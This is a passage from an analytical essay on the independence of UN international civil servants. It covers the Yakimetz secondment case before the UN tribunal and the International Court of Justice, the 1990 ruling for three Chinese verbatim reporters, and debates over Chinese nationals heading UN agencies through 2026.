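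Yakimetz had already gone to the tribunal, which ruled against him on 8 June 1984. All three members agreed that everyone involved, including Yakimetz, had regarded his contracts as secondments, and that he had no legal right to expect another contract. They disagreed about whether the Secretary-General had given the required consideration to a career appointment. The majority held that he had, calling this the "plain and simple inference" from the letter of 21 December, but criticised the Secretary-General for not saying so at the time. The tribunal's president, Ustor, also thought Yakimetz was ineligible, since the Soviet government would have had to agree to a career appointment too. The vice-president, Kean, dissented because he thought the UN had illegally denied Yakimetz proper consideration.

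The majority also mentioned his plan to change nationality. It cited the view of some delegates in 1953 that officials who broke their ties with their own country no longer met the conditions for UN employment. Under that view, defying Moscow would in itself have been a reason for a Soviet official to lose his job.

### The International Court's opinion

At that time a committee of member states could ask the International Court of Justice to review the tribunal's judgments. The committee voted 16 to 9, with one abstention, to request a review of this one. The Soviet Union voted against, and the United States, Britain and France voted in favour.

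The Soviet government and the Secretary-General both defended the tribunal but disagreed about what it had decided, and Yakimetz made good use of this in his written comments. The Soviet government maintained in its statement that the tribunal had found legal obstacles to employing him again, while the Secretary-General's lawyers maintained that it had found no bar to considering him for a career post. The lawyers also conceded that the Secretary-General could have reappointed him without asking Moscow. The American government argued that no valid secondment could have begun in 1977, and that if one had existed, Yakimetz ended it by giving up his right to return to his Soviet job.

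The Court gave its opinion on 27 May 1987. It held unanimously that the tribunal had not failed to exercise its jurisdiction, because the tribunal had at least considered whether a legal obstacle existed. It also held, by eleven votes to three, that the tribunal had made no error of law relating to the Charter.

The majority based its reasoning on a narrow view of what the Court should review. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 27 May 1987* (1987), the judges said their role was not to retry the case or substitute their own opinion for the tribunal's. The tribunal could have treated the officials' statements as evidence that the lack of Soviet consent had dominated the decision, but it chose to believe the Secretary-General. Any mistake in that choice was one of judgment about the facts, not about the Charter. The Court pointed out that merit,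 the "paramount" consideration in Article 101, is not the only one. It also noted that the view of 1953 had never appeared in a General Assembly resolution, and that the tribunal's decision did not depend on it.

Some of the judges who voted with the majority were uneasy. Ago (1987), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Ago*, wrote that he found this judgment less clear and thorough than the tribunal's other work. He wanted a proper appeal court for UN staff that could re-examine the facts as well as the law.

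### The three dissents

Stephen Schwebel of the United States, Sir Robert Jennings of Britain and Jens Evensen of Norway agreed with the answer to the first question but not with the answer to the second. They thought that Yakimetz had a right to be considered for a career appointment, though not a right to receive one, and that nobody had considered him.

Jennings (1987) gives the most careful analysis, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sir Robert Jennings*. He compared the letters and observed that Yakimetz had asked to be considered for a career post in the exact words of the Assembly's decision. The reply repeated his phrase "most staff members" and told him that he was not like them because he was on secondment. Jennings concluded that the personnel office had not considered a career appointment because it wrongly believed that Soviet consent was legally necessary. The Secretary-General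 first treated the career appointment as a separate question when defending himself before the tribunal.

Jennings also objected on principle, arguing that the tribunal existed to make sure that officials used their discretion lawfully. There was "no purpose" in having a tribunal if it accepted an administrator's assurance given after the event and without evidence. He conceded that the Secretary-General might have refused the appointment even if he had considered it properly, but argued that a decision made under a mistake of law was invalid regardless.

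Schwebel (1987), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, pointed out that for most of 1983 the UN had kept Yakimetz out of its headquarters, including the cafeteria, because his presence might be disruptive. This evidence is hard to dismiss, and Schwebel asked whether anyone could believe that the same administration was seriously considering employing him for life. He also argued that his colleagues had misunderstood their job, because the Assembly had made the Court the final authority on staff regulations based on the Charter, and the Court had said in an earlier case that it could examine the facts "in full liberty".

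Evensen (1987), the third dissenter, pointed out in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Evensen* that the founders of the UN had rejected Yugoslavia's 1945 proposal to give governments a veto over the appointment of their nationals. If former secondees needed the approval of the government that had seconded them to take a career post, he argued, the post would be "a kind of secondment contract in disguise", and governments would have the rejected veto over anyone they had ever seconded.

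The Secretary-General's lawyers had one strong reply, which was that member states had made representations to him on both sides, so any decision would have pleased one side. His agreement with Moscow therefore does not prove that he obeyed Moscow. But this also makes his reasons more important, since only they could show whether he had decided independently, and he had not recorded any. The dissenters argued more convincingly about the letter. The majority's position is defensible only as a view about the limits of the Court's role.

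The case settled less than the headlines suggested. A government could refuse to extend a genuine secondment, but it could not legally veto a career appointment for the same person. By 1987 even the Secretary-General's lawyers accepted this. In practice, a Secretary-General who wanted to avoid a quarrel could still let the contract expire and say afterwards that he had considered the alternatives.

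### Three Chinese reporters after June 1989

Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao were verbatim reporters, who produce the written record of speeches. They had trained at the Beijing Institute of Foreign Languages while the UN paid their stipends. Each trainee promised to work for the UN for at least five years if selected. The three passed the UN's examination in 1984 and joined the staff that September on five-year contracts, which described them as "on secondment from the Government of China".

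They had little previous employment from which they could have been seconded. Before entering the institute, Qiu had taught English and then worked for a state trading corporation until 1978. Yao had taught at an agricultural college in Shanghai. Zhou had never had a job. The UN could not produce any agreement with the Chinese government about them or say what posts they would return to.

Qiu, Zhou and Yao were good at their work. On 1 May 1989 their department asked the personnel office to put six Chinese reporters, including Qiu and Yao, on probationary contracts, the usual step towards a career appointment. It made the same request for Zhou on 26 June, after the Chinese army had crushed the student protests in Beijing on 4 June. Qiu and Yao took part in protests against the crackdown.

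In August the department changed its mind and told the personnel office to ask China for two-year extensions. The tribunal later found the UN's explanations for the change unsatisfactory and unsupported by documents. China agreed only to the end of the year and announced that it would recommend successors. Officials from its mission also telephoned the UN's director of staff administration and sought him out in conference rooms to insist that Chinese language staff continue to rotate, but nobody kept a record of these conversations.

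In October the three applied for career appointments. They told the UN that they feared for their safety if they had to go home. The UN refused in December and let their contracts run out on 31 January 1990. Their right to live in the United States depended on those jobs.

### The demand for their salaries

The three reporters had joined the unit with three others, for whom China had agreed to longer contracts. In a letter to the Secretary-General, they wrote that China had singled them out because they "had refused to accede to its repeated demands" for their salaries. They said they had evidence that the Chinese government forced its nationals at the UN to hand over their pay, much as the Soviet government did with its own.

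The Secretary-General's office replied that he was examining deductions from and supplements to UN salaries across the organisation, and had raised the matter with member states. The reporters asked the tribunal to declare that the UN owed them the money, which they wanted paid from the Tax Equalization Fund. The UN uses this fund to even out the effect of national taxes on its staff's pay. The reporters presumably reasoned that a compulsory payment to one's government is a tax, whatever the government calls it.

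The tribunal did not rule on this claim. The three reporters had submitted it to the Secretary-General only on 20 March 1990, three weeks after filing their case, and he had not yet decided it. The tribunal therefore declared it not receivable "at this stage". The order refers to money that the reporters had remitted to the Chinese mission, but the tribunal made no finding on how the practice worked or how many people it affected.

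### The argument from trust

The UN defended its refusal of career appointments with the three reasons it had given the reporters in writing on 15 January. The first was that Chinese delegates were the main users of the Chinese language service, so the service could work only if they had "confidence that their statements, both oral and written" would be fairly rendered. A delegate might well doubt that a reporter who had publicly condemned his government would record his speech accurately. This reason would apply to any organisation whose members distrust one another. The second was that the unit could not function if colleagues were hostile to one another over politics, and the third was that ending the rotation of staff would endanger the training programme in Beijing.

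The United Nations Administrative Tribunal ruled for the three reporters on 25 May 1990. It first found that they had never been seconded, although their contracts described them as seconded and Zhou himself had admitted that the government had seconded him. The Tribunal reasoned that a secondment is "an objective situation" that nobody can create by asserting it. The UN therefore should not have asked China whether to renew their contracts, or complied with the answer.

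On the career appointments, the tribunal accepted that the Secretary-General may consult governments before he appoints someone. It said it appreciated the concern about delegates' confidence, but it found no facts to support it. Nobody, including the Chinese government, had complained in 1989 about the reporters' work or their behaviour towards colleagues. The UN was trying them for their imputed intentions, on "arbitrary suspicions on the future conduct of the Applicants". If one of them did later falsify a record, the Secretary-General could discipline him.

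The tribunal found no evidence that China had threatened to close the training programme, and observed that the department would hardly have proposed six probationary contracts under such a threat. It did not object to rotation, provided that the UN organised it through genuine secondments and did not rule out career appointments.

This reasoning protects the individual official very well. If an employer could dismiss people because a government distrusted them, every government could choose which of its nationals served on the staff by distrusting the others. But the reasoning does little to reassure a delegate who suspects a reporter. Even knowing that the reporter has a clean record, the delegate may decide to speak less freely. Anyone who doubts a verbatim record can compare it with a recording of the speech, but the problem is harder when users cannot check the work, and the tribunal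 did not have to consider such cases.

The tribunal ordered the UN to give the three reporters career appointments from 1 February 1990. Under the rules at the time, the Secretary-General could decide within 30 days to pay compensation instead, which the tribunal set at three years' net base salary each. It exceeded the usual two-year maximum because the reporters had reasonably expected a career, and because the UN's wavering between career posts, extensions and nothing had been a particular ordeal in the circumstances of 1989. One of the judges, Jerome Ackerman, added that the UN had denied them due process, and that he regretted even the appearance that their pleas for safety had counted against them.

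Yakimetz lost his case and the reporters won theirs, although in both cases a government had opposed keeping the staff concerned. One difference is that Yakimetz had held a real government position. Another, less creditable to the system, is that the UN had given him almost no reasons, whereas it had given the reporters its reasons in writing, and the tribunal could test each against the files. In 1984 the tribunal made up for the missing reasons with an inference in the UN's favour. By 1990 it was putting written questions to the UN and demanding documents, which was much closer to what Jennings had wanted.

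### Applying the test

Suppose a transport ministry lends an engineer to the UN for six years, under an agreement signed by all three parties that states the dates and guarantees her job, seniority and pension at the ministry. After six years the UN wants to keep her and the ministry wants her back. The UN cannot extend the loan without the ministry's consent, but she can resign from the ministry and apply for a career appointment at the UN. Under the General Assembly's 1982 decision, the UN would have had to consider her application seriously. It could have listened to the ministry's objections and rejected her for its own reasons, but it could not have treated the ministry's refusal as final.

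Suppose a statistician at a private university joins the UN because his government nominated him. His contract contains the words "on secondment", but no ministry has ever employed him and nobody has promised him a job. Five years later the government writes that it has chosen his successor. He is not actually on secondment, so the letter has no legal effect, and the UN must decide about his contract on its merits.

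The test is weak because a government can satisfy it with some paperwork. If the government gives each nominee a ministry post, signs an agreement and guarantees a right of return, the Secretary-General must take its wishes into account. The test also doesn't help officials on genuine loans who would like to stay but are afraid to resign.

### Later changes to the rules

In 1995 the General Assembly abolished the procedure that Yakimetz had used to reach the International Court. By 1994 staff and governments had applied for review 92 times, and the committee had referred only three cases, according to a report by the United Nations. The Court had upheld the tribunal in all three. In 2009 the Assembly replaced the old tribunal with two new ones, the UN Dispute Tribunal and, above it, the UN Appeals Tribunal. The Appeals Tribunal gave staff a second court of the general kind that Ago had proposed.

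The contracts changed in the same year. The UN stopped offering new permanent appointments and introduced "continuing" ones, which also have no end date. Under criteria the Assembly adopted in 2010, officials normally become eligible after five years of continuous service on fixed-term contracts with good appraisals, and then compete for a limited number of places. The staff regulations also came to state that a fixed-term appointment carries no expectancy of renewal or conversion, however long the person has served. An official in Yakimetz's position would therefore have to win a competition, whereas Yakimetz needed to show only that nobody had considered him.

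The International Civil Service Commission, which regulates conditions of service across the UN system, revised its standards of conduct in 2013. Under the revised standards, officials should not accept supplementary payments from a government in connection with their UN work, and governments should not offer them. Such a rule is easier to apply to extra pay than to salary that officials hand over to their governments. An official who takes extra pay has broken the rule and can refuse the next payment, but one who gives up part of his salary under pressure is the victim and has to report his own government to get help.

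## Chinese nationals in senior UN posts, 2007 to 2026

Qiu, Zhou and Yao worked in a language service, well below the staff who direct policy. By August 2019 Chinese nationals headed four of the UN's fifteen specialised agencies, which have their own members, budgets and executive heads. American officials began to argue that these people served Beijing, much as an earlier generation had argued about Soviet staff. An official accused of this may be taking instructions, favouring their own country without being asked, or only carrying out a policy that the member states have set.

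### From one department to four agencies

In 2007 the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, put the Chinese diplomat Sha Zukang in charge of the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA), which writes economic reports and services many UN meetings. Three more Chinese diplomats, Wu Hongbo, Liu Zhenmin and Li Junhua, have led it since. This is hard to reconcile with the General Assembly's principle that no post should be the exclusive preserve of one state, but China was not the first country to hold a senior post this way. French officials have run the peacekeeping department since 1997, and Americans have run the political affairs department since 2007.

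Margaret Chan, a former health director of Hong Kong whom China had nominated, took over the World Health Organization (WHO) in the same year. Chinese nationals became heads of the four agencies later. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, keeps a list of Chinese nationals in senior international posts. Its *PRC Representation in International Organizations* (2021) gives the careers of all four agency heads.

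| Agency | Executive head | In office | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) | Li Yong | 2013 to 2021 | Vice-minister of finance |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Zhao Houlin | 2015 to 2022 | Engineer in a ministry's design institute, then senior ITU posts from 1999 |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Liu Fang | 2015 to 2021 | Twenty years in China's aviation administration, then eight as an ICAO director |
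| Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | Qu Dongyu | 2019 to present | Vice-minister of agriculture |

All four had worked for the Chinese state, but Zhao and Liu had also spent years inside the agencies they came to lead, where colleagues from other countries could judge them. The case that Beijing places its own people is stronger for Li and Qu, who came almost directly from government.

Three of the four had left by the end of 2022, and a German, an American and a Colombian succeeded them. USCC's *People’s Republic of China (PRC) Representation in International Organizations* (2026), current to 23 April, shows Qu as the only Chinese head of a specialised agency. It has no entry for ICAO, but the Colombian, Juan Carlos Salazar, took over there in 2021. The commission found no Chinese nationals in the top leadership of WHO, the UN Environment Programme or UN-Habitat, each of which had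 at least one in 2021.

A good number of Chinese nationals still serve one level below the head of an agency. In April 2026 they included deputy heads at UNIDO, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the International Monetary Fund. Xu Haoliang was acting head of the UN Development Programme from June to December 2025, then returned to his post as deputy head.

### What China asks of its citizens

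The critics' broadest argument would apply even to an official who had done nothing wrong. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every citizen to support, assist and cooperate with the state's intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. Neither article exempts citizens who live abroad or who have sworn an oath to an international organisation. An official who received such a request would have to disregard either the law or the oath.

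Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 reaches. The same law requires the intelligence agencies to respect citizens' rights, and it punishes obstructing intelligence work but sets no separate penalty for declining to help. The wording probably matters less than either side suggests, because a government unrestrained by independent courts can pressure citizens without citing a statute, as the KGB did for decades.

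Nearly all Chinese vice-ministers and ambassadors also belong to the Chinese Communist Party, whose members swear to carry out its decisions, keep its secrets and remain loyal to it. Article 100 bars UN staff from taking instructions from a party as well as from a government. A member might work at the UN for years without hearing from the party about the job, but other governments cannot check this.

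The USCC also marks officials connected to the "united front", the party's effort to win over influential people outside its ranks. An official qualifies through membership of a group that does such work or an honour at one of its prominent events. Li Bo, a deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund, is marked because he was once vice-chairman of a federation for returned overseas Chinese. That role is evidence of his standing in China but not evidence about any decision he has taken at the Fund.

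China publicly treats service to an international organisation as compatible with service to China. In November 2026 ITU members re-elected Cheng Jianjun, a director of China's National Data Group, to the twelve-member board of experts that interprets the radio regulations and helps settle disputes over interference. *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that he was due to chair the board in 2027. It described this as both recognition of a Chinese expert's impartiality and a sign that the world expects China to play a larger part in governing radio frequencies. The UN's founders might not have objected to China's view, since the Preparatory Commission of 1945 also believed that officials served their countries' higher interests by serving the UN. One former official has described on television what he did when the two kinds of service conflicted.

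### Wu Hongbo's account of a removal

In December 2018, more than a year after he left DESA, Wu Hongbo said on a talk show on CCTV, China's state broadcaster, that Chinese nationals who are international civil servants must firmly defend the motherland's interests in matters of sovereignty and security. As an example, he said he had ordered the removal of Dolkun Isa from a forum on indigenous peoples at the UN in New York. Isa, a German citizen, is a leader of the World Uyghur Congress, which campaigns for the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. UN guards had escorted him out of the forum in April 2017 without giving a reason.

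Wu himself gave China's interests, not the safety of the meeting, as his reason for keeping Isa out. At China's request, Interpol had circulated a notice seeking Isa's arrest, which might have made a cautious official of any nationality worry about letting him in. But Germany had seen no reason to act on the notice, and Interpol cancelled it in February 2018.

Nothing in Wu's account shows that Beijing told him to do it. He presented the decision as something a Chinese official would naturally do, so on the public evidence he acted out of national loyalty. That still breaks Article 100, which forbids more than taking instructions. Of all the public allegations against Chinese officials, this one has the best evidence, because Wu supplied it himself. He had left the staff by the time he gave this account, so the UN could no longer discipline him.

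In 2019 China made Wu its special representative for European affairs. Liu Zhenmin, his successor at DESA, became China's climate envoy in 2024. An official who hopes for such a post has a reason to avoid annoying the government that will fill it. The League's Noblemaire committee identified this problem in 1921. Officials from other countries can have the same incentive. Jeffrey Feltman, an American who ran the UN's political affairs department until 2018, became a US special envoy in 2021.

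### Taiwan's exclusion from ICAO

Taiwan manages some of the busiest airspace in Asia but has no seat at ICAO, which sets the safety rules for international flights. It attended ICAO's assembly as a guest in 2013, when relations between Beijing and Taipei were good. In 2016 Taiwan elected a president whom Beijing distrusted, and ICAO did not invite it to the assembly that year or in 2019. Critics blamed Liu Fang, who was Secretary General both times.

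The timing fits the state of relations between Beijing and Taipei much better than it fits the nationality of the Secretary General. Taiwan received no invitation in 2022 or 2025 either, when Salazar was in charge. WHO is an even better comparison, because Margaret Chan was Director-General both when Taiwan attended its annual assembly as an observer, from 2009 to 2016, and when Taiwan lost its invitation in 2017.

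Taiwan's exclusion is therefore mainly a policy of the member states, and it continued after a Colombian replaced Liu. In 1971 the UN General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's only lawful representative, and the agencies followed. The United States argues that the resolution does not mention Taiwan and does not bar it from technical meetings. That is a reasonable reading, but most member states have not been willing to challenge Beijing on this, and a secretariat cannot easily do so alone.

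ICAO's behaviour on social media is harder to explain this way. In January 2020, as the coronavirus began to spread, its Twitter account blocked researchers and others who had raised Taiwan's exclusion. ICAO said it was protecting its feed from irrelevant and offensive material. No member state had voted for the blocking. The staff responsible may have been anticipating what Beijing or their Secretary General would want, or they may have been irritable and bad at public relations. The public record does not show who gave the order.

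### The cyberattack on ICAO

In November 2016 an analyst at the American defence company Lockheed Martin warned ICAO that hackers had got into its systems and were using its website to infect visitors' computers. The Canadian broadcaster CBC published internal documents about the attack in February 2019. Investigators had linked the attack to Emissary Panda, a hacking group that security researchers connect to the Chinese government. According to CBC, members of ICAO's own technology team had obstructed the response and tried to hide how badly they had handled it. CBC also reported that Liu set aside internal recommendations to investigate them. ICAO replied that the report exaggerated the damage and that the agency had since improved its security.

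The documents show that the Secretary General failed to pursue her own staff over an embarrassing mistake, as managers of every nationality do. They don't establish that she was protecting China, although she is a Chinese national and the suspected attacker was linked to China. The hackers wouldn't have needed her help, because they were inside the system before the investigation began.

Liu did have a conflict of interest, however, and it was visible at the time. When a Soviet under-secretary-general oversaw the inquiry into alleged Soviet chemical weapons in the 1980s, nobody could trust that the delays were innocent, whatever had caused them. Liu could have passed the decision on the technology team to a deputy or an outside investigator, which would have protected both her and ICAO. The case shows poor management. There is no evidence that she acted on instructions, and whether she acted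 out of sympathy remains an open question.

### Zhao Houlin and Huawei

In April 2019 the United States was urging its allies to keep Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, out of their new mobile networks. Zhao told reporters in Geneva that nobody had produced proof against the company, that the concerns had more to do with politics and trade, and that it would be unfair to blacklist Huawei before finding anything wrong.

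Zhao had some support on the facts. A week earlier, the board that oversees Huawei's security in Britain had reported serious defects in the company's engineering, but British security officials did not think that Chinese state interference had caused them. The American case, however, rested on what Beijing could require Huawei to do in future, not on a discovered back door, so Zhao's demand for proof did not address it.

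The ITU allocates radio frequencies and sets technical standards, and Huawei takes part in its work as a company member. As Secretary-General, Zhao did not need to take a side in a dispute about one member company's sales. His remarks look like national sympathy, although an official who believed in open markets could have said the same about a Finnish company. It is unclear whether Zhao would have.

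The remark had little effect on the ITU's work. In 2019 Huawei and several Chinese partners proposed to the ITU a redesign of the internet, "New IP", which Western governments feared would make state control easier. Committees of governments and companies set the ITU's standards. They did not adopt the plan, and a Secretary-General who favoured it could not have made them do so.

### Qu Dongyu at FAO

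The first complaint about Qu concerns how he got the job. Member states nominated five candidates for the 2019 election, according to FAO (2019). The Cameroonian candidate withdrew shortly after China wrote off about $78 million of Cameroon's debt. Diplomats told reporters that Chinese officials had pressed delegates to photograph their secret ballots. Qu won in the first round with 108 of 191 votes.

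Nobody has proved that there was a bargain with Cameroon. Proof of one would support a serious charge against the Chinese government and show how much Beijing valued the post, but it would not be evidence of what Qu did once he held it.

One of his critics' two main complaints about his conduct in office is that FAO agreed in 2020 to cooperate with CropLife International, the pesticide industry's trade association. Hundreds of campaign groups protested. A Chinese state company owns one of the association's members, Syngenta, but the other large members are American, German and Japanese, so the agreement is better evidence that he is friendly to the industry than that he was doing China a favour.

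The other complaint is stronger. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments thought FAO was slow to respond and too cautious about naming Russia as the cause of the disruption to food supplies. They pressed for a special meeting of its council, which took place in April. Qu's caution matched Beijing's position, but one would also expect it from the head of a technical agency that has Russia as a member. FAO also published estimates of the war's effect on food prices and proposed a fund to help poor countries pay for imports. The evidence is about equally consistent with sympathy for China's position and with ordinary bureaucratic caution.

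FAO has reported Qu's view that the organisation is enjoying a "renaissance", but executive heads tend to say such things, so the members' votes are more useful evidence. FAO (2023) announced three candidates for the next election, and that July Qu won a second term with 168 of 182 votes. The result suggests that few governments regarded him as a Chinese agent, but it falls well short of proving him impartial, because governments often back an incumbent who is certain to win.

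### The detention of Interpol's president

Meng Hongwei was a vice-minister of public security when Interpol's members elected him president in 2016, and he kept his ministry post. He disappeared on a trip to China in September 2018. On 7 October the Chinese authorities announced that they were investigating him, and Interpol received his resignation the same day. In January 2020 a Tianjin court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for taking bribes of about $2 million. His wife, who received asylum in France, says the case was political.

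Meng was not an international civil servant in the strict sense. As Interpol's president, he chaired its executive committee part-time, while a full-time secretary general, Jürgen Stock of Germany, ran the staff. Meng's election worried human rights groups because China had used Interpol notices to pursue dissidents, but Interpol cancelled the notice against Dolkun Isa during Meng's presidency.

The case gives no evidence that Meng followed instructions at Interpol. When the party expelled him in 2019, it accused him of, among other things, refusing to carry out its decisions, although the announcement did not connect this with his work at Interpol. The case does show that China was prepared to detain the head of an international body without warning the organisation. Even if Meng took bribes, as he may well have, Chinese officials elsewhere could see that a high international office had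 not protected him. An honest official with family in China would have to consider that before refusing a request from home. Perhaps the strongest reason to worry about Chinese nationals in these posts is that they are so exposed to pressure from their own government, and they are the first to suffer from it.

### How many Chinese nationals work for the UN

China has fewer UN staff than the debate about its influence might suggest. In *China ramps up push for more UN jobs*, Lynch (2025) reported that in December 2023 the UN counted 137 Chinese nationals and 378 Americans on its staff, and classed both countries as underrepresented. No Chinese nationals held the rank of assistant secretary-general, compared with five Americans.

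These figures must cover only the posts subject to geographical distribution, since the secretariat as a whole had about 33,000 staff. The UN uses only those posts to judge whether a country is underrepresented. They are mainly professional and senior posts paid for from the regular budget, and make up roughly a tenth of the total. The figures therefore leave out most support staff, most people in peacekeeping missions and everyone in the separate agencies, but they are still a fair guide to who holds the permanent policy jobs in New York and Geneva.

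The gap looks odd given that in 2025 the United States owed 22 per cent of the regular budget and China just over 20 per cent. The target range for a country's staff numbers depends mostly on its budget contribution, but also on membership and, to a small degree, population. China's contribution was only 0.72 per cent in 1995, so its target has risen far faster than any country could develop experienced officials.

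China is now building its presence at the UN from the junior levels up. It had 773 UN interns in 2022 and 2023, more than any other country, while the United States had 532. It also had 70 junior professional officers, compared with 26 Americans. Junior professional officers are entry-level officials whose own governments pay for their posts, and many later compete for regular jobs. Rich countries have used the scheme for decades. A young official who owes a first job to a government may feel some obligation to it, but this applies equally to German and Japanese officers.

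Some senior Chinese officials at the UN have strong reputations. In July 2025 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, made Guang Cong his envoy to the Horn of Africa. Guang had worked for the Chinese foreign ministry before spending more than two decades at the UN, including in Afghanistan, Lebanon, Sudan and South Sudan. Richard Gowan, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told Lynch that most people he had asked thought Guang deserved the job. He called Guang "quite unusual" among Chinese nationals for having real experience in peace and security.

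### American campaigns and Chinese defeats

China has also lost elections. Tang Qian, a senior UNESCO official, ran to lead the organisation in 2017 and got five of 58 votes in the first round. A more important defeat came in March 2020 at WIPO, which handles international patent and trademark applications. Wang Binying, who had worked there since 1992 and had been a deputy director general since 2009, lost to Daren Tang of Singapore by 55 votes to 28.

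The United States had campaigned hard against Wang. American officials argued that a country they accused of stealing intellectual property should not control the body that protects it, and WIPO does hold patent applications before they are published. China's ambassador in Geneva, Chen Xu, accused Washington of putting pressure on other governments. The American officials focused on China and said little about what Wang had done in her 28 years at WIPO. Those years had given WIPO plenty of evidence about her loyalty, but her opponents thought her nationality outweighed it. She returned to her old job as deputy, where she presumably had as much opportunity to leak secrets as before, and still held it in April 2026.

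The ITU is the clearest example of American competition for posts. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American with a long career there, succeeded Zhao in January 2023. In the summer of 2026 the US ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, told Congress that Washington was backing an American for a second term at the ITU "to set those rules of the road". If a Chinese ambassador had said this about Zhao, Washington would probably have cited it as evidence that he worked for Beijing.

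Bogdan-Martin won her second term as ITU secretary-general in Doha on 12 November 2026. Neenan (2026), in *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU*, introduced her as "the U.S.'s preferred candidate". Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* gave the result as 164 of 173 votes and called her "the US representative", although a secretary-general does not represent any state. None of this shows that she takes instructions from Washington. A government can campaign for one of its nationals in the hope of gaining influence while the candidate intends to serve everyone, and assessments of Chinese candidates have to allow for the same possibility.

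In August 2025 Americans also held the top jobs at the World Food Programme, UNICEF and the International Organization for Migration, while a Chinese national led only FAO. Courtney Fung, an academic at Macquarie University, told Lynch that China often seeks obscure posts instead, such as those in auditing departments and credentials committees, where influence attracts less notice.

### China's demand for jobs in 2025

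The second Trump administration cut American funding for the UN, and the secretariat proposed to shed 20 per cent of its workforce. According to the officials and diplomats who spoke to Lynch, Chinese diplomats took the opportunity to ask for more posts, including senior ones, and argued that any cuts caused by the loss of American money should fall most heavily on American staff. One UN official said the Chinese reminded people that they were the second-largest contributor and paid in full and on time. In fact, China had started to pay late in the year, which made the UN's cash shortage worse.

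The first request was ordinary. China was below its target, and the same official thought the Chinese were "not doing much different from what other states do" and were only more open about it.

The demand about cuts is much harder to defend. It would penalize an American translator or economist for a decision by Congress or the White House, and it treats the staff as national contingents, the model Drummond rejected in 1919. It would also set a precedent China might regret if it ever fell behind on its own payments.

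### The congressional hearing of July 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee discussed Chinese influence at a hearing on UN reform on 22 July 2026. IANS's *China's growing UN clout alarms US lawmakers* (2026) reports that Waltz said the United States had to "fight and win" the contest over UN agencies, and named the WIPO result as an example. Jeffrey Bartos, the State Department's representative for UN management, complained that Americans were underrepresented relative to what their country paid, and wanted more of them in leadership posts. UN figures support his complaint about underrepresentation, and also support Chinese diplomats who make the same complaint about their own nationals.

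Waltz also said Washington had demanded that the secretariat stop using a "slush fund" associated with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and power plants abroad. He was probably referring to the UN Peace and Development Trust Fund, which China finances and an office in DESA helps to manage. DESA, under its Chinese heads, has promoted the initiative as a way to meet the UN's development goals. Guterres, who is Portuguese, made much the same case in speeches in Beijing. So the nationality of DESA's heads need not explain the UN's enthusiasm, and China's money may explain more of it. Still, a fund that ties a department to the foreign policy of its head's home country is a bad arrangement, because it makes the head's motives impossible to judge.

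The most dramatic claims at the hearing were about peacekeeping troops rather than UN staff. *US lawmakers accuse China of using UN peacekeeping forces to spy* (Magnier, 2026) reports that the Republican congresswoman Sheri Biggs said Chinese peacekeepers were concentrated near ports, mineral resources and possible military bases. Waltz replied that he did not doubt they served as "eyes and ears on the ground" for the Communist Party, though he praised their equipment and would not discuss intelligence in an open session. Governments lend peacekeeping troops to the UN in national units, and the soldiers remain members of their own armies. Because they are not international civil servants, the claim may be true, but it is not evidence about the loyalty of Chinese nationals on the UN staff.

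### The FAO election of 2027

Qu's second and last term ends on 31 July 2027, and FAO's members will choose his successor by secret ballot that month. The European Union wants the post. No European has held it for 50 years, according to RTÉ's *No EU candidate yet agreed to run as UN food agency chief*. EEAS's *EU Heads of Missions meeting*, a note from the EU's diplomatic service, lists Phil Hogan of Ireland, Maurizio Martina of Italy and Luis Planas of Spain as the three European nominees seeking the votes of 193 members.

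The EU wanted a single candidate by July 2026, but none of the three governments would give way. In September The Irish Times' *Phil Hogan's UN job race* (2026) reported that a decision was unlikely before the end of the year, and that officials feared the split could cost Europe the election. In February Italy's agriculture minister, Francesco Lollobrigida, had explained his government's reasons by saying that "Italy deserved to have that role" in an important organisation based in Rome (Eunews, 2026). His government was even backing an opposition politician, Martina. Lollobrigida argued from what Italy deserved rather than from Martina's experience as a deputy director at FAO since 2021.

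If any of the three wins, China will no longer head a specialised agency, unless it gains another one first.

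## Research on nationality and officials' conduct, 2000 to 2026

Italy, Ireland and Spain quarrelled for a long time over one job at FAO, presumably because they expected to gain something from it. Since about 2000, researchers have tried to measure what a government gains when one of its nationals holds an international post. Their work bears on three claims that people often treat as one: that states compete for posts, that officials favour their home countries, and that officials act on their governments' instructions.

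Each claim needs its own evidence. A government may fight for a post because it wants prestige or wrongly expects the official to be grateful. An official may favour their home country without hearing from its government, out of sympathy, familiarity with its firms or hope of a later job there. Instructions can also fail to show up in the figures researchers collect. Soviet officials who showed draft papers to their mission did not direct any money to Moscow, so a study of spending would not have detected this.

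### Who gets the senior posts

Competition for posts is the easiest of the three to document. The UN's yearbooks list about 80 of the secretariat's most senior posts each year, and researchers have traced the nationality of the people who held them from 1947 to 2007. Since 1950 Sweden has had about 0.1 per cent of the world's population but 4.3 per cent of these posts. China averaged about 1 per cent of them. Americans held more than 30 per cent in the UN's early years, and their share then fell steadily until about 1980. Countries that invested in diplomacy gained more posts. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts typically rose by 0.6 to 0.7 of a point.

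The five permanent members of the Security Council make up less than 3 per cent of the UN's membership but received more than 20 per cent of senior nominations between 1995 and 2022, according to Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring member state dominance over UN senior appointments* identifies 23 secretariat posts that rarely pass from one country's nationals to another's, about 15 per cent of all posts at the ranks of under-secretary-general and assistant secretary-general.

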